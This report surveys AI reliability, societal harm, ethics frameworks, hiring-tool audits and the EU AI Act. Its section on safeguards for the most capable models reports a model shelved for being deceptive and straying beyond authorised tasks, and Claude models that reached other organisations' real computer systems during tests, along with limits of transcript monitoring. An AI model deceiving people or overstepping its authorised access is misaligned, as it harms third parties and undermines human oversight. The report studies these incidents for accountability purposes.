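*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture, where firms rely on the same algorithm, can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rely on its own evaluators or use a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, even if the ranking is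 wrong, whereas its own evaluators would give it an independent opinion.

The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first on either list must be better on average than the one ranked second on that list. Second, a firm must do better when the competitor that chooses before it is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt regardless of what the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

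When firms share an algorithm, the loss may be tiny. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order. If human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time, both firms will choose the algorithm. Their two hires will then be worth a combined 4.47 points on average, compared with 4.48 if each firm had used its own evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it analyzes, but it leaves the question open for other models.

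These results concern the average quality of hires. Rejected applicants care more about whether every employer will reject them, and they may benefit less than one would expect when employers use different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the overlap. But the more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, applicants may therefore find it harder to avoid the remaining mistakes by applying to another employer.

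Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used various language models to choose, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20 percent figure does not measure injustice.

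The simulation also showed benefits. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one also gave less of an advantage, which helps people who have little time to apply. It roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, whereas with random choices it multiplied the chance by about seven. Firms hired best when they all used the latest models, whose accuracy made up for their similarity.

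In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) provide stronger evidence of unfair exclusion. They asked ten openly available language models to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and changed only one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but it also raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten models from 5.6 to 17.3 percent.

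That rise could be harmless, since ten perfect judges would all reject the weaker applicant in each pair. The differences between groups are harder to justify because the qualifications were the same. Between 12.2 and 21.7 percent of applicants were rejected by every model, depending on their combination of race, gender and age. Bone and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bias against older applicants, which grew in eight of the ten models during post-training. An audit of a single model might find only a modest bias, and would not show that an older applicant could face the same bias at the next firm.

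### Systems that work well for a harmful purpose

Some harm is intended. Smuha describes political campaigns that use personal data to build psychological profiles of voters and manipulate them with tailored messages, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The number of votes such methods have changed is disputed. If they work, greater reliability makes them more dangerous because the campaign manipulates more people. The harm also reaches citizens who never saw a message, since they live with the election result.

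More accurate surveillance can also harm society. Engineers might improve the police's face-recognition system until it recognised everyone equally well. The police would then make fewer wrongful arrests and treat people of different skin colours more equally. But the system would also make it easier for a government to identify everyone at a demonstration, and people might stay at home for fear of being identified. An auditor who looked only at error rates would see the improvement but miss this harm.

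### When people stop checking

Organisations often answer such worries by promising that a person will make the final decision. Optum's defence depended on hospitals combining the score with other information. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw additional data, but 19.2 percent of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9 percent. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected very little, though they may not deserve all the blame because administrative rules also influenced enrolment.

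Officials may lack the knowledge to assess an AI system's output, as Smuha points out, and when cases pile up, a thorough review looks like a delay. The national fraud model produces 29,300 files. If a proper investigation takes four hours and an investigator works 1,600 hours a year, the government needs about 73 investigators. If it has 30, they can spend little more than an hour and a half on each file, and the easiest way to save time is to accept the score. Smuha considers this a societal harm because officials who can't judge a decision can't really answer for its legality, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never claim a benefit.

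A more reliable system can let more mistakes through if staff check it less carefully. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 5 percent of cases, and staff, knowing this, catch nine out of ten. Uncorrected mistakes then affect 0.5 percent of cases. After an upgrade, the system makes mistakes in only 1 percent of cases, but staff relax and catch just one in five, so uncorrected mistakes affect 0.8 percent. These figures are invented, and real staff might stay more alert, but a buyer should still measure the error rate of the system and its staff together.

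### The case for making systems work

All the cases so far involve systems that do roughly what their makers intended. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that critics of AI too easily accept that the systems work. Many systems in use don't, and debates about whether an application is ethically desirable can distract from its failure to do its task. The paper opens with a man who went bankrupt after Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, falsely flagged him and more than 20,000 others for fraud.

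Raji and colleagues sort the failures by origin. Some systems are built for impossible tasks, such as recognising criminals by their faces. Others fail because of poor design or missing safety features, or break down when conditions change after launch. In other cases, the supplier exaggerated what the product could do. People harmed by these failures often have little power to avoid the system, so ensuring it works is an ethical duty as well as a technical one.

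This argument has a practical advantage, because a regulator can act against a broken system without first settling what fairness requires. People who disagree about whether the state should score welfare claimants can agree that it should not falsely accuse thousands of them. Consumer protection and product liability law already deal with products that don't do what the seller promised.

Raji and colleagues' argument conflicts less with the health study than it seems to. They use "functionality" to mean that a system does the job people need it for, which includes what engineers call validity. In that sense, an algorithm that is supposed to find the sickest patients but finds the most expensive ones does not function, even though it is reliable in the ISO sense. The argument is strongest against systems that have a legitimate purpose but do the job poorly. It has little force against a voter-manipulation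 system, which society would be better off without even if it worked perfectly.

### Two benefits scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no machine learning, though people often cite it as an AI disaster. From 2015 the government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where the details were missing, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

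A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while receiving benefits. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income and would receive a demand for repayment. She would then have to prove the debt wrong, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. Automation let the government increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

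The software did the division correctly every time, so a reliability engineer who tested it against its specification would have found very little wrong. The fault was the assumption that people earn the same amount all year, which is least likely to be true of people who need unemployment benefits.

Machine learning played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though not the largest one. From 2013 the tax administration used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of errors. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the system didn't display the reasons for a high score.

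Much of the damage had causes other than the model. In some of the best-known cases, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used it. The administration also interpreted the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The courts accepted this for years. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A better model would have sent fewer innocent families for review, but it would not have helped families whom officials found by other means, or those facing ruin over a small mistake they had made.

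### What reliability can contribute

When a system has a legitimate purpose and the right target, fewer failures mean less harm. If the national fraud model flagged 0.5 percent of honest claims instead of 2 percent, 14,850 fewer households would face an investigation. Society could benefit even more if the change spared honest claimants in the district where residents had begun to avoid claiming.

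A reliable system can spread an injustice across a whole country, but reliability also makes some harms easier to find and repair, because consistent decisions leave unusually clear evidence for anyone allowed to examine it. The American health algorithm treated similar records in the same way, so researchers could measure its bias at every score, and a single change to what it predicted removed most of that bias. Correcting thousands of doctors, each with different and partly unconscious preferences, would have taken longer.

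People who look beyond the system have to make other decisions, and they need safeguards that give them the power to act. Test results for one hiring model don't show how many other employers use a similar one, and a low error rate doesn't make it right to identify demonstrators. Testing also can't establish whether a scheme is legal. In 2014, before Robodebt began, an Australian government department received legal advice that averaging people's income in this way was not consistent with the law.

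## Which development methods and safeguards do the frameworks prescribe, and do they work?

AI ethics frameworks prescribe many ways to find problems early, including impact assessments, tests, audits and consultation. They are vaguer about what an organisation must do with the results. Organisations can ignore warnings, as the Australian government did when it launched Robodebt despite legal advice against it. Few researchers have checked whether the prescribed methods reduce harm.

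### Before anyone builds the model

A harmful project is easiest to change while it is still a plan. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a 2023 questionnaire mainly for public officials who buy AI systems, starts with questions that are more about the project than the software. Officials describe the system's purpose, explain why AI is a proportionate way to achieve it, and identify the people the system may affect. They then go through UNESCO's principles, noting the procedures they have for each and the good or bad effects they expect.

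The welfare agency would have to explain why it wants to score every claim instead of, say, investigating a random sample. If it consulted a tenants' association, it might learn that a family can lose their flat after three weeks without housing benefit. It could then require from the start that payments continue during a check. A lawyer working through the same questions could ask which statute lets the agency use the data.

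NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions. *Map* means describing the system's purpose, setting and likely effects in enough detail to decide whether to go ahead. *Measure* means testing for the risks identified and tracking them over time. *Manage* means deciding what to do about each risk and paying for it, and includes having a way to switch the system off. *Govern* applies throughout and covers who is responsible, how staff are trained and how much risk the organisation accepts.

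Someone mapping the fraud project should notice the skewed fraud records. The agency could then measure the problem with a random sample of claims and manage it by retraining the model on that sample. But if nobody notices the problem at the mapping stage, the agency will have no reason to commission the sample.

The EU guidelines recommend consulting the people a system affects, before launch and regularly afterwards. Residents could tell the agency which streets investigators used to visit. They may also be the only source of information about neighbours who have stopped claiming, because those people no longer appear in the data. Consultation is therefore one of the few methods likely to detect societal harm. But the agency decides whom to consult and can ignore the answers.

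### When no trade-off is acceptable

According to the EU guidelines, ethical principles will sometimes conflict. The guidelines give the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime but involves surveillance that limits people's liberty. Developers should identify such conflicts, weigh them using evidence, document their decision and keep reviewing it. If they find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". The guidelines rule out weighing certain rights, such as human dignity, against other goods.

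The rule is less drastic than it sounds, because the words "in that form" allow developers to change the system and try again. Suppose the agency cannot justify stopping the rent of 1,980 honest households a year to catch 800 frauds. It cannot launch that version, but it could keep paying until an investigator has read the file. If each of the 800 fraudulent claimants collects an extra €600 in the meantime, the change costs €480,000 a year, which the agency might well accept. But if the model worked only with claimants' medical records and the agency could not justify using them, there might be no acceptable version, in which case the project would have to end.

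NIST has a similar rule. If a system poses unacceptable risks, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage those risks sufficiently.

Both rules leave the decision to the organisation that wants the system. A manager whose budget depends on the fraud model can nearly always find some trade-off acceptable, and the agency does not have to tell anyone how close the decision was. The rules would be harder to evade if the agency wrote down in advance which results would stop the project. For example, it might stop the project if more than 100 honest households went without a payment in the first year, and have someone outside the fraud department count them.

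### Rules, explanations and tests

Once a project goes ahead, the EU guidelines offer five kinds of technical method. One is to build rules into the system's architecture for what it must always or never do, and to monitor compliance with a separate process. The agency could install a program that blocks any order to stop a payment unless an investigator has signed it. This would protect tenants however badly the model erred, because the program doesn't depend on the model. The method works only for rules that a computer can check, which excludes a rule such as "never treat a claimant unfairly".

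"Values by design" means considering privacy, security, fairness and the law from the first design decision. A team working this way would have questioned the nationality indicator in the Dutch childcare benefits model before training the model. But removing an input is often not enough. The American health algorithm was biased even though it did not use race, and in a benefits model without nationality, the claimant's district might still act as a proxy for it.

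Explanation methods show which inputs raised or lowered a score. If a self-employed claimant enters a weekly income in a monthly field, an investigator who sees "very low income" at the top of the explanation can quickly spot the mistake. But the explanation would not reveal that the agency's fraud records are skewed. It would correctly show that the claimant's district raised the score, and an investigator who believes the district is full of fraud would find that convincing.

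The experts want developers to test every component, including the data, against several measures, using as diverse a group of testers as possible. They also recommend red teams, people who deliberately try to break a system, and "bug bounties", rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. A red team could submit hundreds of slightly different claims to see whether a fraud ring could work out the threshold. But because it looks for ways to break the software, it would probably not discover that honest people had become afraid to claim.

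Finally, developers can publish quality indicators showing how well their system performs and how they tested it. The most useful indicator for the agency would be the share of flags in each district that are correct, but a supplier that chooses its own indicators may advertise the low error rate instead.

### Boards, certificates and complaints

The non-technical methods in the EU guidelines include regulation, codes of conduct, standards, certification, education and diverse design teams. The experts also suggest that organisations appoint a person or a board to oversee ethical questions. A board could catch the deliberate targeting of poor districts, which no software test would classify as an error. It would need access to the threshold settings and the power to change them, but the guidelines do not require either.

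ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and the effects on individuals and societies, audits itself, corrects the problems it finds, and then repeats the process. This routine is good at catching neglect, such as a new claim form that nobody tested with the model.

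An outside auditor can certify an organisation's procedures under this standard. The agency could be certified while wrongly flagging 1,980 households a year, as long as it had assessed the effect, accepted the risk and kept the records. The EU experts seem to have foreseen that people might misread a certificate, since they warn that certification can never replace responsibility and should come with ways to review decisions and obtain redress.

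Redress is the only one of these methods that helps a household after the harm has happened. The EU guidelines call for accessible redress mechanisms, with particular attention to vulnerable people. If one in ten of the 1,980 wrongly flagged households complained, even a perfect complaints office would help only 198 of them and leave 1,782 without redress. The agency would do better to pay the missing rent and any late fees automatically whenever an investigator clears a household.

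The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the EU's experts published in July 2020, turns the guidelines' seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system, preferably with a team from several professions. One question is whether the organisation has a procedure to stop users relying too much on the system, and another is whether it has assessed effects on society beyond the system's users. These are good questions to put to the agency, but it could answer "yes" to the first even if its procedure did little to prevent over-reliance.

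| Tool | What the agency has at the end | Harm it could catch | Who checks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (2020) | Answers under seven headings | Investigators who accept every score; effects on people who never claim | The agency itself |
| NIST's framework (2023) | A record of risks, measurements and decisions | Skewed fraud records; extra wrong flags in one district | The agency, unless a law or contract requires more |
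| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment (2023) | A written case for the project and its expected effects | Rent withheld during a check; a scheme without a legal basis | The agency, unless the government requires more |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Documented procedures, perhaps a certificate | A software update that nobody tested | An outside auditor, if the agency wants a certificate |

### How to tell whether a safeguard reduced harm

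A completed questionnaire is evidence that the agency followed a procedure. To learn whether a safeguard reduced harm, someone has to measure the harm and estimate what it would have been without the safeguard.

The agency could do this fairly easily for its policy of paying until an investigator has read the file. If it has 40 offices, it could introduce the policy in 20 chosen at random, then count how many honest households in each group miss a rent payment over the next six months. If 200 households miss one under the old policy and 20 under the new one, chance could hardly explain the gap, and a recession or a new claim form would have affected both groups. The agency should also compare fraud losses to see what the policy costs.

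Such trials are harder to run for a whole framework than for a single policy, and harder for societal harm, which may take ten years to appear and isn't confined to one office. In its 2023 framework, NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. More than 350 stakeholders piloted the EU assessment list, but they were commenting on its questions, not measuring its effects. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of harm from similar systems with and without an assessment under ALTAI or UNESCO's questionnaire, so the main argument for these tools is still that their questions are sensible.

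### An ethics code and eleven dilemmas

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a code of conduct more directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The participants faced 11 dilemmas, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. About half, chosen at random, read a short version of the code and had a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

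The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran a cleaner program whenever they detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

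This is weaker evidence against codes than it appears. With groups this size, a difference on a single dilemma would have to be nearly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten would probably have gone undetected. The control group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested what the text of the code adds to a general reminder. Participants also reported only what they would do. A real developer with a deadline and a manager might behave worse, or might use the code to justify refusing.

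McNamara and colleagues did find that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards were willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 were. Stories of real harm may influence developers more than principles do, or students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. The study cannot separate these explanations because it did not assign students to hear about Volkswagen.

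### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

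The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.3 and comply, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

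*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found no audit for about 95 percent of the employers, but nobody can tell from this how many were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if its output outweighs every other criterion, overrules other conclusions such as a human decision, or is the only thing the employer considers. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that it isn't covered, or may use no such tool.

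Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might supply evidence for one. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it, or only made it harder to monitor.

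The audits that employers do publish also have problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits from 44 reports for *Auditing the Audits*. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. About 16 percent of the reports used artificial test data, which the law allows when there are too few real applicants. In some cases, the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In a large sample, random scores are roughly equal on average for every group, so these audits could hardly have found bias.

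Missing information causes more trouble, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose that, in addition to the 100 men and 100 women, the tool assessed 50 people whose sex is unknown, and that all 50 were women. If none of them advanced, the success rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all of them advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for audits that disclosed how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28 percent could still have been below 0.8.

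The four-fifths rule can also mislead when people apply it to a different kind of decision, such as whom to investigate for fraud. In the district where the agency's investigators used to concentrate, the fraud model leaves 92 percent of honest claimants alone, compared with about 98.7 percent elsewhere. The impact ratio is 0.93, above the 0.8 threshold, but honest people in that district are six times as likely to face an investigation. The ratio compares the large shares of honest claimants left alone, which obscures the difference between the small shares flagged.

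The New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, checked how well city officials enforced the city's AI hiring law up to June 2025. The officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75 percent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

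New York City has also been slow to govern its own use of AI. In 2023 the comptroller criticised its agencies' "incomplete and ad hoc approaches", and three years later found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

New York's experience is a reason to redesign audit laws, not necessarily to abandon audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a rule against overwriting old audits, since several employers had replaced the previous year's results at the same web address. These changes would make it much easier to check whether employers follow the procedure. To find out whether discrimination falls, researchers would still need data on whom employers hire, preferably from before and after the law took effect.

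### Safeguards for the most capable models

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models mostly test them against their own standards. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

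OpenAI's decision is close to what the EU experts meant by not proceeding "in that form", though the company was applying its own standards. It also shows that a product with a lot of money behind it can fail the company's tests. By contrast, one of the New York auditors issued verdicts of "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm that reported any failure. The public never used OpenAI's model, so the amount of harm the decision prevented is unknown.

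Outside review can show whether a company's reasoning is sound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models into separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

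If the risk was low because the models could not do much damage, it is not evidence that the safeguards work, and the same safeguards may prove too weak for the next generation of models. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Reviewers depend on what a company lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither. METR had more access for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates research. In that *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

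For the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This may be a good reason, since such information could increase risk, but the public cannot check most of the important evidence behind METR's conclusions.

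Testing can also cause harm. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards that limit the released models' use for cyberattacks, so preventing harm depended heavily on isolating the test environment.

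The search for these incidents shows how easily an organisation can undercount harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, without finding another case as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but Claude might share blind spots with the models under review, which belong to the same family.

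Four incidents in 481 million transcripts do not establish a failure rate of about one in 120 million. In most of those transcripts, the model presumably had no connection to an outside system, so they are weak evidence about the risk.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. It also names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, but nobody had made sure that the test environment was offline.

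## What changes when trustworthiness becomes a legal duty?

The 2019 ethics guidelines are not legally binding, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 turns some of their requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems. Providers, meaning those who develop a system or market it under their own name, must keep evidence that they meet these requirements. Authorities can inspect that evidence, order changes or take the system off the market. Companies that violate the requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so the welfare agency might not be fined at all.

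### What the Act takes from the guidelines

Under Article 1, the Act's purposes include promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Recital 27, in the explanatory preamble, lists the seven requirements of the guidelines but describes them as non-binding. It recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct and encourages standards bodies to take them into account. An authority therefore cannot fine a supplier for neglecting "societal and environmental well-being" as such. The fine must rest on a numbered article, and most of the demanding articles apply only to high-risk systems.

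The Act promotes trustworthy AI but, as *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out, sets no explicit policy goal for human trust.

The benefit model would count as high-risk because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Providers of some listed systems can avoid this classification by showing that their product poses no significant risk, but not if the product profiles people, as a fraud score does. Because the agency trained the model itself, it is both the provider and the "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system.

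The Act also bans some practices, including social scoring, which the EU experts had disagreed about in 2018. The ban covers scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Using data from housing claims to check housing claims is probably legal, but a fraud score that drew on claimants' friendships or shopping might not be.

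### Acceptable residual risk

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout the system's life cycle. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate those risks under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and update their assessment with what they learn after launch. They should remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers the information they need.

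Some risk will remain, and the provider may go ahead only if this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall risk matters because small risks add up. If five independent faults each leave a 1 percent chance that an honest household misses a rent payment during the year, each might look acceptable alone, but the chance of missing at least one payment is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent.

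Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. If the agency found that its model wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claims, it couldn't then make 2 percent the target.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This excludes much of what makes a wrong flag harmful. Changing the software won't shorten a city's six-month queue for appeals. A company that sells hiring software also has little control over how many employers buy similar products, even though their widespread use harms applicants whom all those employers reject.

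### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to requiring reliability. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life cycle, but gives no figures. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

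The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that backup or fail-safe plans can help make a system robust, much as the 2019 guidelines recommended. The article also covers feedback loops, which are a serious danger for the agency. If the model sends investigators mainly to one district, they will find more fraud there, and a model that learns from their findings will send even more investigators there. Providers must reduce this risk in systems that keep learning after launch. An agency that retrained its model once a year might argue that the rule doesn't apply to it, although the separate rules on training data would still require it to check for bias.

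*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. For example, the Act doesn't define robustness, so a provider might take it to mean stable performance on the current claim form, while an inspector might expect the model to cope with a recession.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

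According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers are public authorities and organisations that use such a system to judge people's creditworthiness or to price insurance.

The agency would have to describe how and how often it plans to use the model, which groups the model is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It would also have to say who will oversee the model and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then report the results to the national authority.

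But Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the agency must give up the project, and it doesn't require the agency to explain why it needs to score tenants. UNESCO's voluntary questionnaire starts with that question. EU data protection law partly fills this gap by requiring an assessment of whether risky processing of personal data is necessary and proportionate.

### Systemic risk and the most capable models

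For general-purpose models, the Act uses a different test, systemic risk, which does mention society. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable of these models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

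Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties do not include accuracy or robustness. The provider of a general-purpose model that often invents facts breaches none of them unless the model's errors amount to a systemic risk. But if the agency built its fraud check on that model, the whole system would have to satisfy Article 15.

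The definition excludes the benefit model because the model performs only one task. Even if a national version led an entire ethnic group to stop claiming benefits, the harm would not be a "systemic risk" in the Act's sense.

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help providers comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which levels it will accept. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It compares the results with its own criteria, allowing a margin for error, and reports to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before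 going ahead.

The commitments in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are close to those companies made in Seoul in 2024, but they are now backed by legal duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

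Of the four dangers, harmful manipulation is closest to the societal harm that the ethics guidelines address. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole, but they have more freedom to decide which ones matter.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Its main effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The preamble cites delays in producing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules.

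| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as benefits and hiring |
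| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The benefit model therefore has 16 months longer to comply than the 2024 text allowed, and possibly much longer. If a system is already in use when the duties take effect, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Under the 2024 text, older systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. So an agency that launched its model in November 2027 could run it for more than two years before it had to comply.

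The European Union also weakened one duty that bears on human oversight. Organisations previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. This may matter more than it seems, because an investigator who can't tell what a fraud score means is a poor safeguard.

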